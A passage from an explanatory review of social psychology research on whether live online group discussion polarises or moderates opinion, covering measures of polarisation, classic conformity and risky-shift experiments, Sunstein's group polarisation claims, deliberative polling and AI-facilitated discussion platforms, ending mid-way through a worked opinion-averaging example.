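# Polarisation and consensus in live online group discussion: what controlled studies show about social influence

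## What counts as consensus, polarisation and influence in a live discussion

A live online group discussion is an exchange by text, voice or video in which several people are present at once and answer each other within seconds or minutes. Examples include a project team settling its budget in a chat window and a citizens' panel meeting by video, but not a comment thread where replies arrive over days. Social psychologists study these discussions because people's opinions often change during them. Members' opinions may move closer together, which is called convergence. Consensus is a high degree of agreement at the end of the discussion, whatever position the members agree on. Members may also move together towards an extreme or split into camps, and some may tell the others things they do not believe.

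AI agents now also take part in live discussions. An AI agent here is a program that writes its own messages using a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. It may argue like any other member or act as a facilitator, guiding the discussion without taking a side.

The old question of whether discussion polarises people is hard to answer partly because researchers have used the word in different senses. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguished nine in *Understanding Polarization* and warned that their list was incomplete. Only a few of these are needed for studies of small groups, and a handful of made-up ratings is enough to show how they differ.

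### Measuring a change of opinion

When three people rate a policy from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), their average shows which way the group leans. Opinion extremity is the distance between a person's answer and the midpoint of 4, so answers of 2 and 6 both have an extremity of 2. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured extremity this way in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, an experiment with 1,173 people. The range, the highest answer minus the lowest, shows how far apart the members are, and they have converged when it falls.

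A like-minded group, whose members all start on the same side of the question, answers 5, 5 and 6 before talking and 6, 6 and 6 afterwards. A like-minded group on the opposite side goes from 3, 3 and 2 to 2, 2 and 2. A mixed group, which has members on opposing sides, goes from 2, 4 and 6 to 3, 4 and 5. The table adds a mixed group whose answers move further apart.

| Group | Answers | Average | Average extremity | Range |
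|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, in favour | 5, 5, 6 → 6, 6, 6 | 5.33 → 6 | 1.33 → 2 | 1 → 0 |
| Like-minded, against | 3, 3, 2 → 2, 2, 2 | 2.67 → 2 | 1.33 → 2 | 1 → 0 |
| Mixed, drawing closer | 2, 4, 6 → 3, 4, 5 | 4 → 4 | 1.33 → 0.67 | 4 → 2 |
| Mixed, splitting | 3, 4, 5 → 1, 4, 7 | 4 → 4 | 0.67 → 2 | 2 → 6 |

Social psychologists use the term group polarisation narrowly, to mean that a group's average opinion shifts after discussion further in the direction it already leaned. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017) applies the term to groups whose members all start on one side of the neutral point and whose average then moves further from that point. Both like-minded groups in the table polarised by this definition. Each also converged completely, so anyone in either room would describe a harmonious meeting. The division is visible only when the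 two groups are compared, because the gap between their averages has grown from 2.67 to 4.

The mixed group that drew closer has not polarised on any of these counts. Most people would call the one that split the most polarised of the four, since it has a member at each end of the scale, but it shows no group polarisation because its average never moved. The mismatch arises because "polarisation" is used in two senses. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, nearly every definition of opinion polarisation describes a sharpening of differences. Group polarisation in a like-minded group, however, usually goes with shrinking differences between its members.

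Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, a study of organised citizen deliberations, avoid the confusion by giving each movement its own formula. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as neutral. Homogenisation, their word for convergence, is

H = s₁ − s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the group's answers before and after discussion (the standard deviation is the typical distance of an answer from the average). Polarisation is

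P = (A₂ − A₁) × S,

where A₁ and A₂ are the averages before and after, and S is +1 if the group began above the midpoint and −1 if it began below. The sign makes movement towards the nearer extreme positive on either side. Both like-minded groups in the table score P = 0.11 and H = 0.08 on this scale. The mixed group that drew closer scores P = 0 and H = 0.14. A group that starts exactly at the midpoint has no nearer extreme, so P is of no use for it, which is one reason to look at individual extremity too.

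Extremity also ignores which side of the midpoint people are on. If three people all start at 3 and all end at 6, their extremity doubles from 1 to 2. But they have changed sides, and the formula of Luskin and colleagues gives a strongly negative P of −0.5. If a study reported only extremity, the three people would seem to have hardened their original view.

The range can mislead when groups are pooled. Across the six members of the two like-minded groups, answers run from 2 to 6 both before and after discussion, so the range stays at 4. The standard deviation, which reflects everyone's answers and not just the two most extreme, rises from 1.41 to 2 because answers have moved away from the middle. Bramson and colleagues treat these as separate senses of polarisation, calling the distance between the extremes "spread" and the scatter of the whole distribution "dispersion".

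Such differences persist in large samples. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) finds that countries whose political opinions scatter widely are, if anything, slightly less likely to divide into two camps (the rank correlation across 137 countries is −0.31). Neither measure is closely related to alignment, meaning how far people's positions on different issues go together (correlations of 0.08 and 0.02). A ranking of the most polarised countries therefore depends on the measure chosen, and the same holds for discussion groups.

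Affective polarisation is how much warmer a person feels towards their own political side than towards the other side. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who rates their own party 80 and the opposing party 30 scores 50. If an hour's conversation raises the 30 to 45, their affective polarisation falls to 35, even if their views on policy haven't changed. A discussion can therefore make opponents friendlier without bringing them closer to agreement, and a study has to measure both feelings and positions to detect this.

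### Two kinds of influence

None of these numbers shows why anyone changed their view. Research on that question usually starts from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* distinguishes two kinds of influence. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", as when a member first learns of a policy's side effects from someone else and revises their view. Normative influence is an influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another", as when people go along with others to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. The two commonly occur together, but either can occur alone. A person may say what the others want to hear without believing it, or accept an argument from an opponent they have no wish to please.

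Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the influence of others' answers as evidence from the influence of wanting others' approval. They gave 101 students the line-matching task from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. Each student had to pick which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after seeing other participants agree on an answer. That answer was plainly wrong on 24 of the 36 judgments. In the face-to-face version, the other participants were three confederates, who secretly followed the experimenter's script. The students made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the confederates' answers. In the anonymous version, the students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and the average was 5.92. Asch's control group, judging alone, had averaged fewer than one error. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people take others' answers as evidence even when those others cannot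 see or reproach them.

In another version, still with partitions and buttons, the experimenters offered theatre tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors. The average number of errors more than doubled, to 12.47. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to normative influence, and 7 of the 15 students mentioned, unprompted, a feeling of obligation to the others. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a prize for accuracy also gives each student reason to think the others are looking carefully, which makes their answers better evidence. Each condition also had only 13 to 15 students, and many in the anonymous version did not realise that nobody could trace their answers, so some fear of disapproval probably remained there too.

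Committing to an answer, even privately, made students in the anonymous version harder to sway, a result that bears on how later researchers run their experiments. Errors fell from 5.92 to 3.90 when students first wrote their own judgment on an erasable pad that only they would see, and to 1.38 when they wrote it on a signed sheet for the experimenter.

### The standard experiment

Most controlled studies of discussion follow the same plan. Participants first give a private rating on the question. The researchers randomly assign either individuals to groups or whole groups to conditions, such as discussion with or without an AI facilitator. The groups talk for a fixed time, and then everyone gives a second private rating. People who choose different company also differ in many other ways, and random assignment spreads those differences evenly across the conditions. The ratings are private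 because a rating that the rest of the group can see may record little besides normative influence. However, the pad experiment suggests that even a private first rating is a small commitment, which may hold people closer to their starting point than they would have stayed in an ordinary conversation.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) offers a typical case. Groups of three chatted by text for five minutes about how to divide a donation budget among three charities, and each member privately entered a division before and after the chat. The researchers scored each group's consensus from 0 to 100 using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares the disagreement among people with what chance would produce. On their scale, 100 means identical answers and 25 means no more agreement than chance. They then compared the scores from before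 and after the chat.

The task involved real money, which made it more serious than a hypothetical one. But the researchers had told participants that groups with higher consensus would have more weight in the payout. Someone who wanted to help a favourite charity therefore had a reason to match the others in the second "private" answer, whether or not they had been convinced. This makes a rising score weaker evidence of changed minds than it would be in a plain survey.

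A comparison group is as necessary as the second rating, because answers drift even without discussion. A person who ticks 7 on an irritable morning will often tick 6 a week later. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports on two deliberation events whose organisers also surveyed people who did not deliberate. The study uses an index of how strongly initially extreme answers move back towards the average, with higher values indicating a stronger move. The median was 0.564 among those who deliberated and 0.526 among those who only filled in the surveys. Without the second group, readers would have attributed the whole movement to the discussion, which caused at most a small part of it.

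The limits of the response scale can also make convergence alone look like group polarisation, as Turner (2021) showed with a model of the standard experiment in *Four studies of communicative, cognitive, and social factors in extremism and polarization*. For example, if three people's convictions stand at 4, 6 and 8 but the questionnaire stops at 7, they answer 4, 6 and 7, an average of 5.67. If they all answer 6 after talking, the recorded average moves a third of a point towards the extreme, though their average conviction was 6 throughout. Turner applied the model to ten case studies and worked out worst cases, so the analysis shows only that some reported shifts could be false. The concern is strongest for groups that start near the end of the scale.

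### Confederates, AI agents and Deliberate Lab

Discussion is hard to study experimentally because the participants produce the treatment themselves. Whether anyone hears a good counter-argument depends on who happens to be in the room. Confederates give the experimenter some control, because every group can meet the same dissenter or the same unanimous majority. But they are expensive, and they get tired or depart from the script. Deutsch and Gerard avoided these problems in the anonymous version of their experiment, which used no live confederates. Four students sat in their booths at the same time, each believing that they were participant number 3, while a hidden assistant worked switches that lit up the "answers" of numbers 1, 2 and 4.

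An AI agent can argue for a position, whereas lamps can only show a verdict. It can do so in hundreds of groups at once, and the experimenter sets its position, its tone and the number of fellow agents in advance. The treatment is less uniform, however, because the agent writes its messages in reply to what people say. Two groups in the same condition share the same instructions but never receive exactly the same words. Participants may also weigh a message differently if they know or suspect that a machine wrote it, so what the experimenter tells them is part of the treatment.

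Running such a study used to require custom software. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a free, open-source platform, built largely at Google DeepMind, that lets researchers assemble an experiment from ready-made stages without writing code. Participants typically follow a link from a recruitment site, answer a first survey in a "lobby", and wait. A transfer stage then sorts them into groups. Researchers can choose to sort by survey answers, for example to put a supporter and an opponent in each group. The participants chat for a set time, usually under pseudonyms such as Anonymous Owl, then take the second survey and are paid. AI agents can join as participants or as "mediators", the platform's term for agents that have a role, such as facilitator, in one stage. Parisi and colleagues ran their charity experiments on the platform, and Li and colleagues ran their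 1,173-person study on it.

The developers needed several attempts to make an agent behave like a plausible member of a conversation. Early agents replied to nearly every message, so the developers made them decide first whether a reply was called for. Faster models then dominated the chat, so the developers added a typing delay set in words per minute. Agents with animal pseudonyms made puns about their names until the developers instructed them not to. Each of these behaviours could change a study's results. For example, an agent that speaks too often or too fast may sway a group by the volume of its messages, and researchers would then wrongly attribute that influence to its arguments.

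In its first twelve months of public access, the platform saw 597 experiments and 9,195 participant entries. The number of experiments somewhat overstates its use, because 74 per cent of the 222 experiments active in the last six months of that period had no participants. Qian and colleagues take most of these to be trial runs. The practical difficulty is keeping people at their screens. Over the year, experimenters sent 527 attention checks, of which participants passed 395, and removed 393 people from sessions. When someone drops out of a live group of three, it can spoil the data from all three people, whereas a survey would lose only one response.

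### Why the group is the unit

The same dependence among members complicates the statistics. If one eloquent member persuades two others, the data show two changes of mind, but both came from a single event that might not have happened in a different group. Treating the members as independent observations counts that event twice. Some outcomes, such as range or consensus, have only one value per group anyway.

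Statisticians express the loss with the design effect. Let m be the number of people per group, and let ρ (rho) be the within-group correlation: 0 if members of the same group are no more alike in the outcome than strangers, 1 if they are identical. If each person's answer has variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), the average of one group has variance

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With independent people it would be σ² / m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of participants by it gives the number of independent people who would provide the same information. Li and colleagues' experiment had 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. If the within-group correlation were 0.2, a figure chosen here for illustration, the design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, and the participants would provide as much information as about 838 independent people.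 At a correlation of 1, that number would fall to 391, the number of groups. It also falls as groups get larger, so the same number of people in groups of ten, at a correlation of 0.2, would be equivalent to about 419 independent people.

The correlation ρ can change during an experiment. If discussion makes members' views converge, ρ is higher at the second rating than at the first. It can even start out negative if researchers deliberately put opponents together, because when one member is in favour, another is more likely to be against. An analysis that ignores grouping may therefore be harmless for the first rating but badly understate the uncertainty in the second.

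Parisi and colleagues handle the problem by treating the three-person group as their unit of analysis from the start. They calculated how many groups they needed from the smallest difference in consensus they wanted to detect, which for their larger study was 0.19 standard deviations. By their formula, this requires 264 groups, and they recruited 796 people, just enough to form them. But they excluded a whole group whenever one member left, and 225 groups finished, which raises the smallest difference the study could reliably detect to about 0.21 standard deviations.

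## The case that discussion pushes groups to extremes

In *Going to Extremes* (2009), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes, "Groups go to extremes." This is his shorthand for group polarisation, which he considers the usual result of deliberation. People often expect a committee to be more moderate than its members, because the bold and the timid have to compromise. Sunstein drew his claim from experiments that social psychologists had begun almost fifty years earlier.

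### From the risky shift to a "law"

The experiments started in 1961 with Stoner's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Stoner gave male management students twelve stories about someone choosing between a safe and a risky course. In one, a person with a secure lifetime job considers joining a new company that may fail. The students gave the lowest probability of the company being financially sound that would justify the move, so a lower figure meant more willingness to take risks. They answered alone, then reached a unanimous answer as a group, then answered alone again, knowing they were free to differ from the group.

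Sunstein (1999) reports in *The Law of Group Polarization* that in twelve of the thirteen groups, the unanimous answers were consistently riskier than the members' median answer had been. In private, 45 per cent of opinions did not change, 39 per cent shifted towards risk and 16 per cent towards caution. Psychologists called this movement towards risk the risky shift, and others soon repeated the finding.

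The name turned out to be too narrow, because some stories reliably made groups more cautious, such as those about whether to marry or to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The direction of the shift depended on where members started, and those who started further from the middle of the scale moved more. Careless answering can't explain that pattern, because it would pull extreme averages back towards the middle. The scale artefact that Turner modelled is harder to rule out.

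Moscovici and Zavalloni showed in 1969 that the effect was not confined to risk. They asked French students to rate their attitudes to President de Gaulle and to Americans on a scale from −3 to +3. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review of the early experiments by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the averages. After discussion, the students' favourable opinion of de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and their unfavourable opinion of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The groups had to reach a consensus, which might have forced these shifts, but Brauer (2001) points out that members' individual judgments shifted the same way.

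A 1970 experiment by Myers and Bishop comes closest to Sunstein's concern with like-minded company. They sorted people into more and less prejudiced groups. The groups discussed race relations and did not have to agree. On a scale from −9 to +9, the average of the more prejudiced groups moved from −1.10 to −3.01 and that of the less prejudiced groups from 2.94 to 3.41, widening the gap from 4.04 to 6.42. People who gave ratings twice without the discussion did not shift. All ten published studies in the review by Lamm and colleagues found some shift towards the extreme.

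Lamm and colleagues nevertheless doubted that these changes in group averages always meant that members had become more extreme. They imagined a group whose members stand at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. The lone opponent moves to 0, and nobody else changes. The group's average rises from 1.5 to 2, so the group has polarised by the usual measure. Yet the only person who changed their mind became more moderate, and the members' average extremity fell from 2.5 to 2. Lamm and colleagues thought that much of the published evidence reflected minorities giving way like this, but not all of it, because groups with all members on one side could also be expected to shift.

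Sunstein's 1999 paper applied the laboratory finding to juries, courts, political parties and internet discussion groups. If a group's starting lean decides which way it moves, the movement may have nothing to do with the merits of the question. This challenges the assumption, made by defenders of public deliberation, that discussion improves opinions because people pool what they know and correct each other's errors. Two groups of like-minded people that start on opposite sides will move further apart, and at most one of them can be getting closer to the truth. Sunstein concluded that people who deliberate together should hold different views.

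The "law" is a statistical tendency, and Sunstein lists exceptions. Unpersuasive advocates may fail to move a group, and a convincing outlier may move it the opposite way. In a study of juries that he ran with David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, discussion raised high ratings of how severely to punish a company and lowered low ones, as expected. But it raised both low and high monetary awards, apparently because it is easier to argue for sending a company a stronger message than a weaker one. Sunstein also suggested that a group meeting every month would become more extreme each time, but he called this a thought experiment and knew of no study that had tested it.

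### Why a group would move past its own average

Any explanation of group polarisation has to account for why the group's average opinion moves. Conformity alone does not, because members who simply wanted to agree would meet near the average of their opinions, and the average would stay where it was.

According to persuasive arguments theory, discussion polarises groups through informational influence. Each member of a like-minded group knows some of the arguments on a question, and together they know more arguments for their own side than against it. When they talk, each hears new arguments, mostly for the side they already favour, and becomes more convinced.

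Suppose three people are discussing whether to close a town centre to cars. There are five arguments for closing it (A to E) and two against (X and Y). Each person's opinion is the number of arguments they know in favour minus the number they know against.

| Member | Knows in favour | Knows against | Opinion before | Opinion after sharing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B | X | +1 | +3 |
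| Ben | A, C | X | +1 | +3 |
| Cara | A, D, E | X, Y | +1 | +3 |

All three start at +1. After the discussion, everyone knows five arguments in favour and two against, so all three stand at +3. Each reasoned correctly from what they had heard, and nobody gave in to pressure. Arguments A and X changed nobody's position because everyone already knew them. If all three had known all seven arguments beforehand, they would have started at +3 and the discussion would have changed nothing. The theory therefore predicts little movement on questions that people have debated for years. It also predicts that the group would move back towards the middle if somebody brought several new arguments against the closure. This count simplifies real discussion, in which people forget arguments, keep some to themselves and give more weight to those delivered with confidence.

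According to social comparison theory, a group can become more extreme without exchanging any arguments. People like to see themselves, and to have others see them, as a little better than average on whatever their group values. For example, three people who think of themselves as fairly bold might each choose 6 on a ten-point scale of risk, supposing that most people would choose 5. When they learn that the others also chose 6, each moves to 7 to be a little bolder than average again. This is a form of normative influence in which members want to go slightly further than the others in the approved direction, not just match them. The theory does not make clear where the process stops, since three people cannot all be bolder than their own average.

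Experimenters tested social comparison by letting people learn each other's positions without discussing them. This produced a risky shift about half as large as the one that follows discussion. Sunstein notes that the result is ambiguous, because people may also have taken the others' positions as evidence that the risk was worth taking.

Groups made up of two opposed camps offered a sharper test. If members compare themselves mainly with their own camp, the gap between the camps should widen. If they respond to arguments, the gap should narrow, because each camp hears many new arguments from the other. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the gap narrowed a great deal. In 1977 Sanders and Baron criticised the research of Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, the main advocates of the arguments theory. Sanders and Baron thought that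 comparison makes people want to shift, and that arguments make it easier for them to do so. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that several of their studies showed the arguments theory to be an adequate explanation by itself.

Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, which pooled 33 independent tests from 21 articles, largely settled that dispute. Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute to group polarisation and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect. Many of the tests separated things that normally occur together, for instance by showing people positions without reasons. They establish that each process can change opinions on its own. It is harder to tell from them how much each contributes in an ordinary conversation, where every argument also reveals the speaker's position.

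In 1987, John Turner and colleagues set out a third account based on social identity, the part of people's sense of who they are that comes from belonging to a group. People first come to see themselves as members of a side, such as environmentalists. They then form a picture of the typical member, based on both what their side has in common and what distinguishes it from the other side. That picture can be more extreme than the side's average, because a moderate member looks too much like an opponent. Finally, people conform to the picture rather than to the average, which can make their own opinions more extreme.

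The identity account, unlike the arguments theory, predicts that the same people will move towards caution when they compare themselves with a reckless rival group and towards risk when they compare themselves with a timid one. Hogg, Turner and Davidson reported results in line with this in 1990. Sunstein also cites findings that a rival group and a sense of common fate both increase polarisation, but he did not treat the identity account separately because he thought it overlapped so much with the two older theories.

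People may also talk themselves into a stronger view. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Repeatedly stating an opinion made it more extreme, especially in groups whose members reused each other's arguments. A like-minded group could therefore polarise by repeating old arguments, even after it had run out of new ones.

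### Boulder and Colorado Springs

The political experiment that Sunstein relies on most took place in Colorado in 2005. Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie published it in 2007 as *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*. They recruited about sixty people from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. They screened the volunteers to make sure they fitted their city's reputation, then formed five groups from each city, usually of six people. The groups discussed whether the United States should sign an international treaty on global warming, whether it should have affirmative action, and whether same-sex couples should be able to enter civil unions. Members gave private ratings before and after the discussions, and each group tried to agree on a verdict.

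On all three issues, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of many groups disagreed a good deal at the start, and in most of those groups they disagreed much less by the end. The opinions of many people in the two cities overlapped before the discussions, but much less afterwards. The made-up ratings earlier showed the same pattern, with agreement growing within each like-minded group as the two groups moved apart.

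The experiment had no mixed groups, so nobody knows what the same people would have concluded if three from Boulder had sat with three from Colorado Springs. The results support the claim that discussion among like-minded people polarises them, but not the broader claim that discussion in general does. Sunstein himself accepted in a 1999 paper that groups split evenly between two extremes usually move towards the middle. The sixty participants were also in only ten groups, so the effective sample was much smaller than sixty.

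### What changes when the discussion moves online

Psychologists had reason to expect stronger polarisation in discussions over computer networks, because people typing in separate rooms cannot see a frown or hear a hesitation, and they may not know who they are talking to. A team at Carnegie Mellon University was among the first to test the idea. *Social Psychological Aspects of Computer-Mediated Communication* (Kiesler, Siegel and McGuire, 1984) describes the team's research programme.

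In *Group processes in computer-mediated communication* (Siegel, Dubrovsky and colleagues, 1986), groups of three had to agree on answers to career-choice problems much like Stoner's. They talked face to face, through simultaneous computer messages or by computer mail. The groups using computers took longer to decide and contributed more evenly, but they also used more insulting language. Their decisions ended up further from the members' initial choices. This is not necessarily group polarisation, because a group can also move a long way against its original lean. *Using SIDE to investigate group interaction in a realistic computer-mediated context* reports that later work by Sproull and Kiesler found opinions shifting further towards the extreme by computer than face to face.

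The usual explanation was that anonymity loosens restraint. Psychologists call this deindividuation, in which people lose their sense of being individuals whom others can hold to account and start to ignore social norms. Lea and Spears, in *Computer-Mediated Communication, De-Individuation and Group Decision-Making*, proposed almost the reverse, that people who can't see each other follow a group's norms more closely if the group matters to them at the time. This is because they have less to go on besides the group the others belong to. Spears and Postmes (2013), in *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online*, call the developed version of this idea the social identity model of deindividuation effects.

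Spears, Lea and Lee tested the idea in 1990 by varying two conditions independently. Students typed to each other either from separate rooms or from desks facing each other in one office. The experimenters told some students that they were taking part as members of a group, first-year psychology students, and treated the others as individuals. Topics included nuclear power and state subsidies for theatre. Polarisation was strongest among students who were out of sight and thought of themselves as group members, and weakest among those who were out of sight and thought of themselves as individuals. For students who could see each other, the emphasis on the group made no significant difference.

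If anonymity simply removed restraint, both sets of hidden students should have polarised. The identity account fits the result better. The result is also hard to explain with persuasive arguments theory, because the strongest polarisation came with fewer messages and less discussion of the issues. However, the experimenters had told every student which view people like them tended to hold, so some of the polarisation may have been students moving towards an announced norm. Members of an ordinary chat would have to work out that norm for themselves.

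Later results on anonymity are mixed. *Group Polarization and Computer-Mediated Communication* reports two laboratory experiments in which removing visual cues and making people anonymous each appeared to raise polarisation, but removing only the sound of their voices did not. In *The effects of asynchronous computer-mediated group interaction on group processes*, people in different places discussed by e-mail for two weeks, and the predicted effects of identity and anonymity on polarisation did not appear. Because e-mail over two weeks is very different from live discussion, this result is better evidence of how far the laboratory findings extend than of whether they are sound.

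An online discussion can also seem more divided than it is. *Everyday Diplomacy* (Roos, 2022) describes an experiment, first published in 2020 with Koudenburg and Postmes, in which 96 Dutch students formed 32 groups of three. A confederate joined each group as a fourth member. Each group talked both by text chat and face to face, for up to ten minutes per topic. Half of the groups started with chat and half started face to face. Most of the students were not right-wing, and once at least two of them had agreed with each other, the confederate put forward a right-wing view, for example that women are naturally less suited to leading groups. Her first two remarks followed a script, and after that she improvised but kept to her position.

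Nobody became abusive in either medium, and the students expressed about as much disagreement in chat as in person, but they expressed it differently. Coders rated whether each remark took up the one before it, on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average was 2.52 face to face but 1.63 in chat. Typed remarks were also blunter. In person, one student hedged a partial disagreement with "maybe" and "a little bit" so often that it was hard to tell where she stood, whereas a student in chat wrote that the claim was not correct.

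The students took this style personally. On five-point scales, their average rating of how much group members ignored each other rose from 1.68 face to face to 2.20 in chat, while perceived consensus fell from 2.91 to 2.55 and solidarity from 3.63 to 3.33. They thought that the others chose their words less carefully in chat but that they themselves were just as careful as in person. Roos suggests that people blame each other for problems caused by the medium. For example, two people typing at once will miss each other's points, and each will feel that the other wasn't listening.

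The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the feelings. Groups whose remarks connected less well felt more ignored (a correlation of −0.76). But each group contributed only one analysed discussion in each medium, so any two things that chat changes would tend to be correlated, even if neither causes the other. The students were also mostly young women who did not know each other and had good reason to stay polite.

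Students' private opinions did not polarise more in chat. The medium had no detectable effect on how far students moved towards or away from the confederate's view (p = 0.41, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the medium had no effect). It also did not significantly change how widely opinions varied within a group, though that result was closer to significance (p = 0.065). Roos and colleagues chose the number of groups to detect differences in perceived consensus, so they could have missed a small effect on private opinions.

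## The case that discussion moderates opinion

The groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs talked without a moderator, a briefing or anyone from the other city. Scholars who think that discussion moderates opinion attribute the extreme results to this setup. They argue that people's opinions usually move closer together when they hear good arguments from both sides and nobody presses them to declare a position. The main evidence comes from events designed to meet both conditions.

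### Deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue given the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random sample of people, then bring them together, usually for a long weekend. They assign participants at random to small groups, so most groups include people from both sides. Everyone receives a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold differing views checks the briefing for balance beforehand. Moderators make sure the groups cover these arguments, without giving their own opinions. The groups also put questions to panels of experts who disagree. Finally, participants privately answer the same questionnaire again.

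The design works against both causes that older theories give for group polarisation. The briefing and the experts supply arguments that a one-sided group would lack. Participants never vote or try to agree, so they have less reason to match or outdo each other. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) also explain why opinions should move towards the other side. They think many partisans have never seriously considered the opposing arguments, so most of the new arguments they hear in a balanced discussion count against their own position. Persuasive arguments theory predicts the same shift.

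They tested this at America in One Room in September 2019, where 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a weekend in Dallas, in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people did not attend but answered the same questions at about the same times. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 of these as extremely polarised, because most Democrats and most Republicans with an opinion were on opposite sides and at least 15 per cent of each party had chosen the most extreme answer.

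The average positions of the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, the change was significant compared with the control group, counting one proposal on which the parties ended up on the same side. For example, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72, and Democratic support fell from 3.30 to 2.39. This narrowed the gap from 3.75 to 2.33, although the Democrats had moved further from the midpoint of 5. The same thing happened on four of the five polarised immigration proposals. On a $15 minimum wage, Republicans became more extreme (3.26 to 2.57), while Democratic support fell from 8.31 to 6.34. The parties therefore often drew closer because one moved a long way, even as the other became more extreme.

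Partisans who started at 0 or 10 moved closer to those on the opposing side on all 26 proposals. Some narrowing was bound to happen, since a person at the end of the scale can only stay there or move inwards. But the narrowing was also significantly greater than in the control group on every proposal, which the limits of the scale cannot explain.

Affective polarisation fell too, from 52.1 to 41.2 among Democrats and from 47.0 to 31.2 among Republicans, but it barely changed in the control group. Almost all the drop came from warmer feelings towards the other party. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to participants meeting as equals and working on a shared task, which was to choose questions for the experts.

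The experiment tested mixed groups, briefing and moderators together. As Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023) point out in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, every group was mixed, so the experiment can't show how like-minded groups would have responded to the same briefing and moderators. The briefing alone was probably not enough to moderate opinion. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

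The changes in policy views did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both samples again ten months later. Participants had largely returned to their earlier positions, and the effect relative to the control group seemed to have disappeared. But a year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 percentage points among participants and 3.8 in the control group, a difference the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. This suggests that the weekend had a lasting effect, but a swing towards one candidate is not evidence of moderation.

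### What happens inside the small groups

The party averages from Dallas do not show what happened in each room. Luskin and colleagues, whose team includes Fishkin, looked at individual groups in 21 deliberative polls, 16 of them face to face and 5 online. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. This gave 2,601 cases, each consisting of one group's opinions on one issue. The researchers applied the formulas for homogenisation and polarisation set out earlier, and added one for domination, the movement of a group towards its socially advantaged members:

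D = (A₂ − A₁) × R,

where A₁ and A₂ are again the averages before and after discussion, and R is +1 if the advantaged members began above the group's average and −1 if they began below it. The researchers calculated D separately for men, for people with more education and for people with higher incomes, and then for the three advantages combined.

| Change | Average size, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Share of cases |
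|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

Groups converged slightly more often than they diverged. They moved towards the middle slightly more often than towards the extreme, and away from their advantaged members slightly more often than towards them. All of these changes were small on average, even though people did change their minds. The average participant's opinion moved by 0.203, a fifth of the scale.

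Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing the arguments, because social pressure would have produced convergence, polarisation and domination much more regularly than they observed. This inference is indirect, and in a mixed group opposing pressures can cancel out, leaving the average where it was. Random assignment made most groups mixed, and Sunstein never expected evenly divided groups to go to extremes. The study is therefore better evidence against the claim that discussion always polarises than against his claim about like-minded groups.

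### When people average each other's answers

A different argument for moderation needs no moderators, and it applies to like-minded groups too. It starts from a model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly replace their own estimate with a weighted average of everyone's estimates. For three people, person i's next estimate is

xᵢ(t + 1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + wᵢ₃x₃(t),

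where t is the round and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. The weights are never negative, and each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose Dana, Emil and Farah estimate that 4, 7 and 13 percent of a country's population, respectively, was born abroad, and the correct answer is 7 percent. Each then revises their estimate, giving half the weight to their own and a quarter to each of the others. After one round, Dana's estimate is 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 13 = 7 percent.

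| | First estimate | After one round | After two rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 4 | 7 | 7.75 | 8 |
| Emil | 7 | 7.75 | 7.94 | 8 |
| Farah | 13 | 9.25 | 8.31 | 8 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Average error | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

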